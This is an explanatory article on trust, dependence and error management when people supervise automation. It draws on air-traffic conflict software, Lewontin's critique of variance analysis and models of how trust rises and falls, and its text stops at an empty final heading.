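# Emergent variables in human-automation systems: trust, dependence and the handling of automation errors

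## What is an emergent variable, and what does it mean to manage an automation error?

In human factors research, which studies how people work with machines, an emergent variable is a factor that arises from the interaction of a person, a machine and a task, such as how much the person trusts the machine or depends on it. These variables matter most when the machine makes an error, because someone then has to notice the error, work out what happened and correct it. Researchers call this error management.

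Air traffic controllers keep aircraft apart, in much en-route airspace by at least five nautical miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically. Two aircraft are in conflict if they are on course to come closer than that. Suppose a controller supervises software that finds conflicts and resolves them by having one aircraft turn or change height. The software has worked well for months, but one afternoon it does nothing when two aircraft approach each other head-on at the same height.

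Interest in such software goes back to at least 1998, when the National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* traced the pressure to automate to the need for more safety and efficiency, the availability of the technology and the wish to support the controller. The controller is the operator, the person who supervises the automation and must step in when it fails. The task is to keep the aircraft apart, along with the controller's other duties. The software is the automation, which the US Federal Aviation Administration's *Automation* (2003), a chapter in a design standard, defines as a device or system that independently accomplishes a function humans formerly carried out. Common usage is broader and includes functions that a person could do but perhaps never did, so an alarm, an autopilot and an AI assistant all count.

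### The basic terms

Lee and See, in *Trust in automation*, define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. The controller is vulnerable because they are responsible for keeping the aircraft separated, and uncertain because nobody can follow every calculation the software makes. Lee and See argue that trust guides people's use of automation in such conditions, where complexity and unforeseen situations make a complete understanding impractical.

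Dependence is behaviour: using the automation or acting on its output. It takes two forms. A controller who turns an aircraft because the software recommends it is complying. A controller who leaves two aircraft alone because the software is silent is relying on it. (Many authors, Lee and See among them, use "reliance" for dependence of both kinds.)

Trust and dependence are distinct, as an experiment by Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024) shows in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*. Participants identified colours with the help of an automated aid. The aid's reliability rose from 50% to 100% during the task for one group and fell from 100% to 50% for the other. The groups' trust did not differ at any point, yet their dependence followed the aid's reliability. Identifying colours involves little of the vulnerability in Lee and See's definition of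 trust, so the result may not carry over to a control room. Still, it shows that researchers cannot measure only trust or only dependence and assume the other.

Workload is the mental effort a task requires relative to what the operator has available, so the same twenty aircraft can be a light load for a rested controller and a heavy one for a controller at the end of a night shift. Situation awareness is knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. In the example, a controller with situation awareness sees that the two aircraft are at the same height, understands that their tracks meet, and foresees when they will be too close.

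Degree of automation is how much of the task the machine does. It depends on both the stage the machine reaches, from gathering information to acting on it, and how much authority it has at that stage. Software that only highlights two converging aircraft has a low degree of automation. The degree is higher if the software also proposes a turn and waits for the controller's approval, and higher still if it sends the instruction to the aircraft itself. Experimenters can vary this property deliberately. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, gave participants one of three aids for a supervisory control task, each with a different degree of automation. They found that while the aid worked, performance on both the main task and a secondary one was better than under manual control.

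### Detecting, explaining and correcting the error

The controller has limited time to act. If the two aircraft fly toward each other at 480 knots each, the gap between them shrinks by 16 nautical miles a minute. From 80 miles apart, they will be within five miles of each other in about four minutes and forty seconds. A controller who notices them after three minutes has about a minute and forty seconds left to respond.

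The first step in managing an error is detecting it, and a missed conflict is hard to detect because the system gives no alert. The FAA standard requires an automated system to inform its user of failure or degradation, which works for faults the system can detect, such as a lost radar feed. Software that has wrongly classed two aircraft as safe detects no fault and continues to display normal operation. The controller can find the error only by checking the traffic independently. Operators with a good aid and much else to do tend to check less than the situation calls for, which researchers call complacency. Parasuraman and Manzey's review of the experiments, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), found that it occurs when an operator has several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. The word is therefore a little unfair, since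 the controller in the example may have missed the pair while talking to a pilot about something equally urgent.

The next step is explanation, in which the controller works out why the software did nothing about the two converging aircraft. It may have the wrong height for one of them, it may have a resolution ready to issue in thirty seconds, or it may have stopped working altogether. The controller can resolve this conflict by turning an aircraft, without knowing the reason. But a wrong height casts doubt on every decision the software has made about that aircraft, and if the conflict detector has failed, the software may be missing conflicts anywhere in the sector. A controller who skips the explanation may go on depending on the source of the next error.

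Correction is the controller's own instruction to one of the aircraft. It can come too late or steer the aircraft out of one conflict and into another. Automation can also obstruct the correction, so the FAA standard requires that it not interfere with manual performance and that it allow manual override. Researchers use the term return-to-manual performance for how accurately and quickly people do by hand what the automation failed to do. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* reports an experiment very close to the example, in which participants had to resolve conflicts that automation had missed, and the experimenters recorded accuracy and response time.

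In *Flight Deck Disturbance Management*, Nikolic and Sarter (2007) used a flight simulator to study how pilots detected, diagnosed and recovered from disturbances, and how time pressure and the design of the automation affected this. The pilots detected problems late, seldom diagnosed them and recovered inefficiently. The rarity of diagnosis suggests that the three-step sequence of detecting, explaining and correcting errors describes what error management requires better than it describes the behavior of people under pressure, who often go straight from detecting an error to correcting it.

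### Whose error, and which kind?

The disturbances that Nikolic and Sarter studied were breakdowns in coordination between pilot and automation, which raises the question of whose error is being managed. Error management covers both automation errors, such as when software fails to detect a conflict, and operator errors, such as when a controller misreads a height and clears an aircraft into another's path. Part of the literature deals only with human error. Bove (2002), for instance, developed a classification of error events in air traffic management to analyse the mechanisms behind human errors and how people recover from them.

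The distinction matters in practice because people who slip can often compare the result with what they meant to do, whereas an operator facing an automation error has no intention of their own to compare it with and needs some idea of what the machine should have done. Some cases are mixed. If a controller types in the wrong height and the software calculates correctly from it, the output is wrong even though the software worked as designed. An operator who misses an automation error has also, in one sense, made a second error.

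Automation that gives alerts can miss a conflict or give a false alarm when there is none. Johnson's *Type of automation failure* pointed out that earlier research had largely neglected this difference in favour of factors such as overall reliability. It also noted that a miss may lead the operator to fail to act (an error of omission), while a false alarm may lead the operator to act when they should not (an error of commission).

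| | The software alerts | The software is silent |
|---|---|---|
| There is a conflict | Correct alert | Miss: a controller who relies on the silence makes an error of omission |
| There is no conflict | False alarm: a controller who complies makes an error of commission | Correct silence |

People overlook things without automation too, so an omission alone does not prove that the automation caused it. To attribute omissions to the automation, an experimenter has to show that operators overlook more with it than without it.

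Designers can trade missed conflicts for false alarms, or the reverse. Signal detection theory measures how well a detector separates signals from noise by *d′*, which equals *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*). Here *H* is the share of real conflicts that trigger an alert, *F* is the share of harmless pairs that do, and *z* converts each share into a distance on the standard normal curve. Software that catches 95% of conflicts and raises a false alarm on 5% of harmless pairs has a *d′* of about 3.3. If designers lower the alert threshold until the software catches 99% of conflicts, and *d′* stays the same, false alarms rise to about 17% of harmless pairs. Since most pairs of aircraft are harmless, the controller would face many false alarms. Two systems with equal *d′* can therefore leave their operators with very different errors to manage, which a single reliability figure does not show.

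More recent classifications go beyond misses and false alarms. *Framing Automation and Human Error* (van Paassen, Landman and colleagues, 2024) describes a taxonomy by Skraaning and Jamieson that sorts automation errors by the visible symptoms of design problems, with the aim of improving training scenarios. Van Paassen and colleagues propose a complementary taxonomy based on an older distinction between behaviour that relies on practised skill, known rules or reasoning from knowledge. For example, a controller might recognise a frozen display and apply a rule for it. If the software is wrong about one aircraft among twenty, the controller has to reason out the problem, which takes time.

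### Four classes of variable

By the early 2010s, researchers had run many experiments on individual influences on operators, but few had studied error management as a whole. McBride, Rogers and Fisk, then at the Georgia Institute of Technology, judged the process "not well understood" where automation is involved, and set out to identify the factors that contribute to it. Their systematic review, published online in 2013 and in print in 2014, combines research on human–automation interaction and human error, including studies of cockpits, process control, driving and the control of uncrewed aircraft. They define error management as detecting, understanding and correcting errors, and sort the variables that affect it into four classes: automation, person, task and emergent.

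Automation variables are properties of the machine, such as its reliability, the kind of error it tends to make and its degree of automation. Person variables are properties of the operator, such as experience with the system. Task variables are properties of the work, such as how many aircraft there are, what else needs attention and how serious a missed conflict would be. These categories can overlap. Johnson lists accountability as a human-related factor, but if an employer announces that it will review every missed conflict, that accountability could also be considered a feature of the task.

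Emergent variables arise from the interaction of the other three. Trust, dependence, workload and situation awareness are all emergent, since each depends on the person, the machine and the task. For example, the controller's trust in the conflict software reflects the software's record, the controller's past experience with such tools and the kind of traffic on which the controller has seen the software perform.

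From this material McBride and colleagues built a framework for managing automation errors that incorporates and extends earlier models. They also intended it for practical use, and drew attention to the variables that design and training can change. The fourth class differs from the rest because its variables can't be set directly. An engineer can alter how the software displays its decisions, a training department can teach controllers how it fails, and a manager can reduce the number of aircraft in a sector. To influence the controller's trust or situation awareness, they can only change something else and see whether trust or awareness changes too. The classification also doesn't show how much any variable matters, which has to be learned from the experiments.

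Those experiments mostly treat emergent variables as outcomes. Holland and colleagues, for example, changed the reliability of the aid and recorded what happened to trust and dependence. This practice has continued in research on human-AI teams. *Defining human-AI teaming the human-centered way*, a scoping review of that field, found that trust was the most frequently studied outcome, with 11 publications compared with 10 for performance.

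Variables in the fourth class have no single source, so a manager who finds controllers depending too much on the software cannot simply blame the controllers or the software. Parasuraman and Riley observed in 1997 that interactions between factors, along with large differences between individuals, make it difficult to predict when people will use automation. Even a single factor can have opposite effects. According to *Transparent systems, opaque results*, a harder task can make people depend on an aid more because they feel the difficulty themselves, or less because they see the aid make more errors.

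The evidence is divided on whether emergent variables predict how well a person will manage an automation error. In the controller's case, the issue is whether a supervisor who knew the controller's workload and trust in the software that morning could have better forecast whether the controller would catch the missed conflict. *Supporting detection of hostile intentions* cites work by Merritt and colleagues suggesting that trust may not predict how well people detect automation failures. In the return-to-manual experiment, however, changes in a person's own trust and workload were associated with changes in how often that person resolved conflicts the automation had missed.

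## Why can trust or dependence not be credited to the operator, the automation or the task alone?

The argument that trust and dependence have no single source has two premises. The first is that both variables change when the operator, the automation or the task changes and the other two stay the same. The second is that the size of the change depends on the other two. If both premises hold, no fixed share of a controller's trust in the conflict software can be credited to the controller, the software or the traffic.

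Studies support the first premise for both the automation and the operator. Johnson found that false alarms from the automation lowered trust more than misses did. Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018), in *Understanding Is Key*, observed experienced signallers in four UK signalling centres who supervised software that sets routes for trains. A signaller can leave this software alone, set a route before it does, or switch it off over one stretch of track. The signallers behaved in clearly different ways even when circumstances at their workstations were very similar. The software and the trains can hardly explain these differences, though the observations don't show whether temperament, training or the habits of a particular centre caused them.

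In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) gave 17 military aviators four simulated cockpit subtasks to do at once, with automation available for each. The aviators were more likely to hand over the fast-changing subtasks, tracking and resource management, on their own initiative. They also accepted more of the automation's prompts when their workload was higher. The difference between subtasks is better evidence of the task's influence, because workload is itself an emergent variable.

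None of this rules out assigning credit to each factor. If inexperience always added 30 percentage points to how often controllers accept bad advice, and heavy traffic always added 40, we could state what each contributes. The argument therefore needs the second premise, which a small table makes easier to see.

### An invented example

Suppose a control centre uses one version of the conflict software throughout. The software sometimes wrongly recommends a turn that would leave two aircraft in conflict, and the centre records how often controllers accept such advice. All the figures are made up.

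| | Light load | Heavy load | Difference made by load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 40% | 80% | 40 points |
| Experts | 10% | 75% | 65 points |
| Difference made by expertise | 30 points | 5 points | |

A training manager who measures on quiet mornings finds that experts' rate of accepting bad advice is 30 points lower than novices', a reduction of three quarters. In the evening rush, the same manager finds a difference of only 5 points, and the training course looks like a waste of money. Both measurements are correct. A plausible explanation is that experts reject bad advice because they check it against the traffic, so their knowledge helps little when they have no time to check.

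How much of the credit each factor gets depends on the order in which we change them. The best cell in the table (experts, light load) and the worst (novices, heavy load) are 70 points apart. If we start from the best cell, replace the experts with novices and then increase the load, inexperience accounts for 30 points and load for 40. If we increase the load first, load accounts for 65 points and inexperience for 5. Inexperience is therefore responsible for either 43% or 7% of the gap, and nothing in the table favours one order over the other. We could average the two orders, as game theorists do when they divide a coalition's winnings, and get 25%. But that average is a convention for dividing the gap and doesn't measure a separate contribution from inexperience. It also changes whenever any cell does.

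The software is the same in all four cells, so it cannot explain the differences between them, but it can still affect the results. A version that drew each aircraft's predicted path might leave the experts' 10% unchanged but lower their 75% to 30%, because they could then reject a bad turn at a glance. The software could therefore be the easiest cause to change, even though it never varies in the data.

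The second premise is empirical and could have been false. If heavy load had added 40 points for everyone, experts would have gone from 10% to 50%, and the training manager could have quoted a single figure for the effect of expertise that applied to any shift.

### Do the sources interact in real experiments?

The real study closest to the table varies age instead of expertise. McBride, Rogers and Fisk (2011), in *Understanding the Effect of Workload on Automation Use for Younger and Older Adults*, ran two experiments in which younger and older adults did two tasks at once with an automated aid that was right 70% of the time. Workload was low, moderate or high. Both age groups relied on the aid's silence more than they complied with its advice. Under high workload, the younger adults performed worse and complied more, even where complying hurt them. The older adults also performed worse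 as workload rose, but their compliance and reliance did not change.

Taken at face value, this means that the gap in compliance between younger and older adults has no single size, because younger adults' compliance changes with workload and older adults' does not. But a statistically significant effect in only one group doesn't prove that the two groups differ, since the older adults may have shown a weaker version of the same effect. Age is also a coarse stand-in for "the operator", because working memory, eyesight and familiarity with computers vary with it. In Johnson's results, trust did not differ between older and younger participants, but reliance on the automation did, and Johnson attributed that difference to how heavy each group felt the workload to be. An effect of age that works through perceived workload is hard to attribute to either the person or the task alone.

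Pak, Rovira and colleagues (2017) found in *Does the domain of technology impact user trust?* that trust depended on the combination of user group, domain, the automation's reliability and whether it gave information or a decision. They compared young adults, military personnel and older adults across several consumer uses of automation. Other research on older adults also suggests an interaction. According to *Looking for Age Differences in Self-Driving Vehicles*, older adults tend to trust imperfect automation too much in experiments, yet in opinion surveys they view self-driving cars less favorably than young adults do. Part of this contrast may be due to method, because few of the survey respondents had ever used the cars they were judging.

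Task and automation also interact. In the experiments in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, people sorted shapes with a reliable aid, an unreliable one or none. On difficult trials, they were more willing to seek the aid's help and more influenced by it, which helped when the aid was right but could hinder them when it was wrong. In the first experiment, participants worked with one kind of aid at a time, and the aid improved efficiency more on difficult trials. That extra gain was less apparent in the second experiment, which mixed the three conditions at random, so the order in which people met good and bad aids also affected how difficulty and reliability combined.

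Not every pair of variables interacts. The dissertation *Measuring Cognitive Workload in Automated Knowledge Work Environments* found that task complexity changed the effect of automation on workload but the worker's age did not. Researchers therefore have to establish each interaction separately. Still, one sizeable interaction between two sources is enough to rule out crediting each source with a fixed share of a variable. For dependence, there is at least one good candidate, the interaction between workload and age.

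### Lewontin's argument about causes and variance

The general form of the argument comes from genetics, where people have long wanted to know how much of a trait is due to genes and how much to environment. In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, first published in 1974, Lewontin (2006) gives the example of two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, we can measure each man's contribution by counting his bricks. But if one man only lays bricks while his partner only prepares mortar, measuring how much of each material went into the wall can't show who built more of it. Lewontin argues that where causes interact, we cannot assign quantities to the causes of an individual event.

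Lewontin distinguishes dividing responsibility among causes that act together from finding out which of two alternative causes was at work, which is often possible. If a controller missed a conflict because the screen had gone dark, an investigator can establish that and rule out inattention. But if the miss required a working screen, a busy controller and software that was usually right, the investigator cannot attribute it to any one of them alone.

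The usual way round the difficulty is to stop asking about individual events and to ask about variation. Statisticians call the technique analysis of variance. Applied to the invented control centre, it splits the deviation of any observation from the overall average into parts:

*Y* − *m* = (*O* − *m*) + (*L* − *m*) + *OL* + *e*

Here *Y* is the observed acceptance rate, *m* the overall average, *O* the average for operators of that kind, *L* the average for that level of load, *OL* whatever the combination of operator and load adds beyond their separate parts, and *e* random error. The technique then reports the percentage of the total variance that each part accounts for, and these percentages look very much like shares of credit.

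Lewontin objected that the analysis is local, because its averages depend on which people and circumstances happen to be in the sample. In the table, with equal numbers of novices and experts, expertise accounts for about 10% of the variance between the cells and load for 86% if light and heavy load are equally common. Expertise accounts for 42% if load is light nine hours in ten, and 5% if it is heavy nine hours in ten. Only the proportion of busy hours differs between these cases. The controllers, the software and the figures in the table are the same.

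Lewontin also shows that removing a source of variation can increase the variation that remains. In the control centre, with light and heavy load equally common, replacing all the novices with experts lowers the average acceptance of bad advice from about 51% to about 43%. But the standard deviation, a measure of spread, rises from 28 percentage points to more than 32, because experts' behaviour changes most with load. A manager who read the variance figures as shares, and so hired only experts to make the centre more predictable, would make it less predictable.

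One reply is that the question can be legitimate for a population even if it isn't for an individual. We may be unable to say how much of one person's height is due to genes, yet able to say that genes account for more of the variation in height across a country than environment does. *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance* (2006) grants that one factor may well be responsible for more variation than another, but argues that analysis of variance is badly suited to measuring this. The philosopher Northcott later extended Lewontin's criticism of using the technique to justify interventions. These arguments concern how to interpret the statistics, not whether to keep them. A finding that load accounted for most of the variation at one centre last summer is still informative, provided nobody applies the figure to another centre or uses it to forecast what training would achieve. People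 often make these mistakes, at least in genetics. Freese (2006), in *The analysis of variance and the social complexities of genetic causation*, complained that Lewontin's correct observations were still under-appreciated three decades later.

We can still answer the narrower question of how much acceptance of bad advice would fall if these controllers took this course, with this software and this much traffic. In the invented centre, a course that turned novices into experts would cut acceptance by 30 points on a quiet shift and 5 on a busy one.

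### What does "emergent" claim?

In this literature, an "emergent" variable is one that comes from an interaction and usually also changes as the interaction goes on. A controller's trust at noon, for example, depends partly on what the software did at eleven. In philosophy, the word has a stronger sense, describing properties of a whole that no one could predict from any amount of knowledge about its parts. McBride, Rogers and Fisk's fourth class doesn't require that unpredictability. Anyone who has the table can predict how often an expert under heavy load accepts bad advice, but they need to know both the operator's expertise and the workload.

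Research on teams uses the word "emergent" in much the same way. Marks, Mathieu and Zaccaro (2001), in *A Temporally Based Framework and Taxonomy of Team Processes*, defined emergent states as properties of a team, such as cohesion, that typically change over time and vary with the team's context, inputs, processes and outcomes. They separated these states from processes, which are the things members do with one another. UC San Diego's *Definitions of Team Constructs* (2023), a glossary that draws on their paper, lists building confidence as a process, and by the same distinction the resulting confidence would be a state.

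By that standard, the fourth class mixes states with behaviour. Trust and situation awareness are states of a person, and workload is close to one, but dependence is something a person does. Researchers can see a controller's behaviour in the log of accepted and rejected advice, but they have to infer trust from a questionnaire or from the behaviour itself. If they infer trust from the behaviour, they can no longer ask whether trust explains it.

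### Other ways to sort the same variables

In a widely used review of experiments, Hoff and Bashir (2015) divide trust in automation into three layers. Dispositional trust is what people bring to any machine, situational trust depends on the circumstances, and learned trust comes from experience of the particular system. Balfe and colleagues summarise these layers as relating to the individual, the situation and the automation respectively, which looks like exactly the division of credit that Lewontin argued cannot be made.

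The layers only partly match the sources. Learned trust requires a machine with a record, a person who noticed that record, and tasks on which the machine could build it. Two controllers who have used the same software for a year, one in busy airspace and one in quiet, will have learned different things about it. Situational trust covers the operator's mood and self-confidence as well as the difficulty of the task. It seems better to read the layers as a guide to how long each influence lasts. Dispositions persist for years, learned trust lasts as long as the operator's experience of the system stays relevant, and the situation may be over by the end of the shift. On this reading, the scheme is compatible with the fourth class and more detailed, but it covers only trust and does not address workload or situation awareness in their own right.

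A second scheme adds a direction, from inputs to outcomes. It draws on a framework long used in research on teams, which Mathieu et al. (2008) trace to McGrath in 1964. In that framework, inputs such as members' skills and the structure of the task drive processes, and processes produce outcomes. *A Framework to Guide the Assessment of Human-Machine Systems* (Stowers et al., 2017) applies the idea to people and machines. Its inputs are the human, the machine and the environment, nearly the same three classes as before. Attitudes, behaviours and cognition come between these inputs and the outcomes, which are safety and performance. The scheme thus separates trust, an attitude, from dependence, a behaviour, which fixes the mixing described above.

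Placing trust between the inputs and performance is a stronger claim than listing it as an emergent variable, because it implies that trust carries the effect of the inputs through to performance. An experiment that changes the automation and then records trust doesn't show this. The framework also encourages readers to assume that influence runs only from inputs to outcomes, though outcomes also affect trust. For example, a controller who has just caught a bad recommendation trusts the next one less.

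Matthew Johnson (not the Johnson who studied misses and false alarms) and Jeffrey Bradshaw start from interdependence, the ways a person and a machine depend on each other to do a job. For each part of the job, they ask what the person and the machine must each be able to observe, predict and direct in the other. With the conflict software, the controller might need to see which pairs of aircraft the software has examined, know when it will act on them, and be able to overrule it. Someone doing this analysis has no reason to ask how much of the controller's trust is due to the controller. Because the analysis produces design requirements and doesn't measure anyone's state, it is the most useful of the three schemes for a designer and the least useful for a researcher who wants to forecast how a particular controller will do tomorrow.

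The boundaries between the three sources are also less firm than any of these schemes suggests. Ranes and colleagues list prior experience as an environmental factor, but an operator's experience with a system more naturally counts as a property of the operator. Either choice is defensible, yet switching between them would shift a large amount of credit when only the classification had changed. This suggests that the credit does not divide naturally among the three sources.

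### Isn't trust simply a state of the person?

One objection to the fourth class is that trust is an attitude held by a person. If a controller trusts the software too much, the excess trust is only in the controller's head, so trust could be listed under the person and the fourth class dropped.

Trust is located in the controller, but the controller, the software and the traffic produce it together, so it can't be credited to the controller alone. Sunburn is similar. It is located in the skin, but its severity depends on the skin, the strength of the sun and the hours spent outdoors. Fair skin makes a large difference at noon in July and almost none on a winter evening. Ranes and colleagues describe trust as both entirely unique to the individual and dependent on context, and the two descriptions are consistent.

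Software and traffic can affect trust only through what the controller perceives and remembers, which explains why two people can watch the same failure and draw different conclusions. But this doesn't make trust any more attributable to the controller, just as the bricklayer in Lewontin's example doesn't deserve more credit for the wall because all of the mortar passes through his hands.

Researchers measure trust by giving operators a questionnaire, because trust is located in the operator, but knowing where it is located doesn't show a manager where to intervene. If controllers trust the software too much because it displays doubtful recommendations the same way as safe ones, retraining the controllers may be the slowest remedy available.

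The objection is weaker for dependence and workload, because neither is obviously located inside the operator. Dependence is an action toward a machine, so it can't occur without one. Workload depends on the task's demands as much as on the person.

### Doubtful members

Some variables that researchers discuss alongside trust do not fit the emergent class well. The clearest example is trust propensity, a person's general readiness to trust machines, which questionnaires can measure before the person has seen a particular machine. If a controller's propensity stays the same when the centre replaces its software or redraws its sectors, it is a property of the person and belongs with age and experience. This holds even though years of dealing with machines may well have helped to form it. Expertise also develops through experience, and excluding every trait shaped by experience would leave almost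 no person variables in an adult.

Propensity can still contribute to trust. Ranes and colleagues found that aviators with a higher propensity to trust technology reported more trust in the automation they had just used, though the result was barely significant (*p* = .047). Neither propensity nor reported trust predicted how much they used the automation, but with 17 participants, the study could easily have missed a modest effect on use. Balfe and colleagues cite earlier work in which the people most disposed to trust automation lost the most trust when it failed. This interaction between a stable trait and a machine failure suggests treating the trait as an input and the resulting trust as emergent.

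Fatigue is harder to classify because it can have more than one source. A controller who slept badly arrives tired, regardless of the software. But automation can also make people tired. Drivers report more fatigue, and close their eyes for more of the time, when the car does part of the driving than when they drive by hand, and the difference in eye closure is larger among drivers who were already tired. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* lists fatigue with workload and trust as operator states, a label that doesn't specify where the fatigue comes from. It makes sense to count the fatigue a controller arrives with as a person variable, and the fatigue that builds up during the shift as emergent, because how fast it builds depends on the controller, the software and the traffic. To separate the two, a researcher has to ask for a fatigue rating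 at the start of the shift as well as at the end.

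## How does trust rise and fall while someone uses automation?

A controller who trusts the conflict software on Monday may trust it less by Wednesday, after two days of watching it work. Lee and See describe a loop in which trust affects how much the operator uses the automation, and using it gives the operator evidence that changes their trust.

### What trust rests on

Lee and See sort this evidence into performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the automation does and has done, such as how many conflicts the software has resolved or missed. Process is how it works. A controller who knows that the software assumes straight flight will doubt it when pilots are steering around storms. Purpose is why the designers built it. If they meant it for aircraft cruising at high altitude, a controller has reason to be wary of it near an airport.

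Trust that rests on several of these tends to be sturdier than trust that rests on one. Suppose the software misses a conflict after six months without an error. A controller who knows only its record has just seen that record broken. A colleague who also knows that the software fails when it receives a wrong height can attribute the miss to that and keep trusting it with the other aircraft.

Operators seldom work through such evidence deliberately. Lee and See argue that people also judge automation by its category and reputation, and that trust is ultimately a feeling. In an experiment they cite, false alarms made people slower to respond to warnings, but gossip that understated the rate of false alarms counteracted this effect.

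Trust influences dependence but does not fully determine it. In Lee and See's account, beliefs about the automation shape trust, and trust helps form an intention to use the automation, which may or may not lead to use. Other factors also affect use, such as the operator's confidence in their own skill and the effort of setting up the automation. For example, a controller can trust the software completely and still turn an aircraft by hand because entering the request would take too long.

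### The loop and its trap

An operator's trust can stay low even after the automation improves. Someone who distrusts the automation is unlikely to use it, so they have little chance to find out that it has improved.

How easily people can regain trust in automation they have stopped using depends on the kind of automation. A controller who ignores the advice of software that highlights converging aircraft can still see its output and judge how accurate it is. If the software sends instructions to aircraft, the controller can judge its performance only while it is switched on. Lee and See suggest this is one reason trust may not recover fully after automation becomes reliable again.

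Operators also check automation less often when they trust it highly, so they may miss occasional faults and their trust may keep growing. For example, a controller who never looks for conflicts that the software missed will find few of them, and will take this as a sign that the software is good.

The loop can turn a small initial difference in trust into a large one. Suppose two controllers trust the software almost equally, but one is just willing to switch it on and the other is just unwilling. If the software works well for a month, only the first controller's trust will have grown. The loop is therefore one way the operator, the automation and the context combine to produce trust. Lee and See suggest that it may explain why trust is sometimes volatile and sometimes stable.

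### The pasteurisation experiments

Much of the early evidence came from simulated pasteurisation plants. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) describes one such experiment, which Lee and Moray published in 1992. Participants ran a plant with two pumps and a heater, each of which they could control by hand or leave on automatic. They completed 60 trials over three days, the first ten as training, and rated their trust from 1 to 10 after each trial. The experimenters introduced pump faults on trials 26 and 40. Trust rose slightly while the pump worked and fell sharply when the faults occurred.

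Lee and Moray's first model explained each trust rating by the plant's output and the presence of a fault on the same trial. Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues (2023) point out in *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* that this left out memory. The improved model added the previous trial's trust, output and faults, so a fault could keep lowering trust after the pump was working again. In *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, a doctoral thesis on the same kind of plant, John Lee (1992) likewise found that the effects of both brief and continuous faults were spread over several trials. In the thesis's last experiment, operators also monitored automation more often when they did not trust it.

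In Lee and Moray's plant, a fault in one automatic controller did not lower trust in similar controllers that worked independently. Muir and Moray (1996), in *Trust in automation. Part II*, similarly found in two experiments that distrust of one function of a component spread to another function of the same component, but not to an independent component. Any sign of incompetence in the automation reduced trust, even if it had no effect on the plant's overall performance. Operators used the automation they trusted and monitored it less.

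Jieun Lee (2020), a different Lee, describes Muir and Moray's design in more detail and repeats it in the thesis *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*. Operators heated raw milk to between 70 and 85 degrees Celsius while controlling the pump by hand or automatically. Both the pump's response and the display of its flow rate could be exact, have a constant error or have a random error, which made nine combinations. In the repeat, the constant error was 10% and the random error had a standard deviation of 2%.

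Operators in Muir and Moray's study trusted the pump least when its error was random. Lee and See report that a small unpredictable fault damaged trust more than a large constant one. This makes sense if trust depends on what the operator can plan for. An operator can correct a pump that always runs 10% fast by asking for about 9% less, but can't correct in advance for a small error that changes each time.

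These results have been influential even though, according to Jieun Lee, they came from just six male engineering students, who kept the pump on automatic only about 12% of the time. Lee repeated the experiment twice, with 12 students each time, and they kept the pump on automatic 64% of the time in one repeat and 27% in the other. Random error in the display still lowered trust in both repeats, but error in the pump's response had no clear effect on overall trust.

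The repeats also differed from the original on how the basis of trust changes with experience. Muir had expected people to trust a machine first for its predictable behaviour, then for its general dependability and finally out of faith that it would cope with new situations, as partners do in close relationships. Muir and Moray found the reverse order, with faith first. In Jieun Lee's repeats, dependability predicted trust best at every stage but one. Lee and See had already proposed that the order is not fixed, because trust develops from whatever information is available. For example, someone who has read the manual but never run the pump can base their trust only on the designers' stated purpose. With so few people in each study, chance could also explain much of the difference.

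### A rule for updating trust

Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues set out a simple rule that Gao and Lee proposed in 2006. Leaving out random noise, it is:

*T*(*n*) = (1 − *s*) × *T*(*n* − 1) + *s* × *B*(*n*)

Here *T*(*n*) is trust after trial *n*, *B*(*n*) is how capable the operator now believes the automation to be, and *s* is the weight, between 0 and 1, given to the new belief. If *s* is small, trust changes slowly.

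In an invented example of the rule, a controller's trust starts at 50 out of 100 and *s* is 0.1. To keep the arithmetic easy, *B* is 100 after a success and 0 after a failure.

| Trial | Result | Trust afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 50.0 |
| 1 | Success | 55.0 |
| 2 | Success | 59.5 |
| 3 | Success | 63.6 |
| 4 | Success | 67.2 |
| 5 | Success | 70.5 |
| 6 | Failure | 63.4 |
| 7 | Success | 67.1 |
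| 8 | Success | 70.4 |

The failure lowers trust by about seven points, and it takes two more successes to regain them. This rule weights successes and failures equally, but the failure has a larger effect because trust was already above 50 and so had further to fall than to rise.

Low trust can become a trap when people use automation only if they trust it enough. Suppose two controllers switch the software on only when their trust is above 60, and one starts at 62 and the other at 58. After five successes, the first controller's trust is about 78. The second has kept the software off and seen none of those successes, so their trust is still 58, and a gap of four points has grown to nearly 20. The timing of a failure also matters. If the first controller's first trial is a failure, their trust drops to 56 and the software stays off. If the failure comes after the five successes, their trust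 drops only to 70 and they keep using the software.

A second family of models estimates trust from a running count of the automation's successes and failures. *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (Guo and Yang, 2020) represents trust with a Beta distribution, a probability curve between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, *α* and *β*. Each success adds a fixed amount to *α*, and each failure adds a fixed, possibly larger, amount to *β*. Average trust is *α*/(*α* + *β*).

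Suppose both numbers start at 5, a success adds 1 and a failure adds 2 (these values are also invented). After five successes, average trust is 10/15, or 67%, and a failure lowers it to 10/17, or 59%. After 45 successes, it is 91%, and a failure lowers it only to 88%. Trust becomes more stable as the record gets longer, which Yang and colleagues list as a regular feature of people's trust. Under Gao and Lee's rule, the fiftieth trial can change trust as much as the first.

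No single setting of either model will fit everyone. *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics* (2024) fitted a Beta model to each participant separately and found three distinct types of trust over time. In a driving experiment, *Clustering Human Trust Dynamics for Customized Real-time Prediction* (2021) found that trust commonly grew, fell sharply after errors and then partly recovered. But drivers' initial trust varied so much that the paper recommends customised models.

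### Do people overreact to failures?

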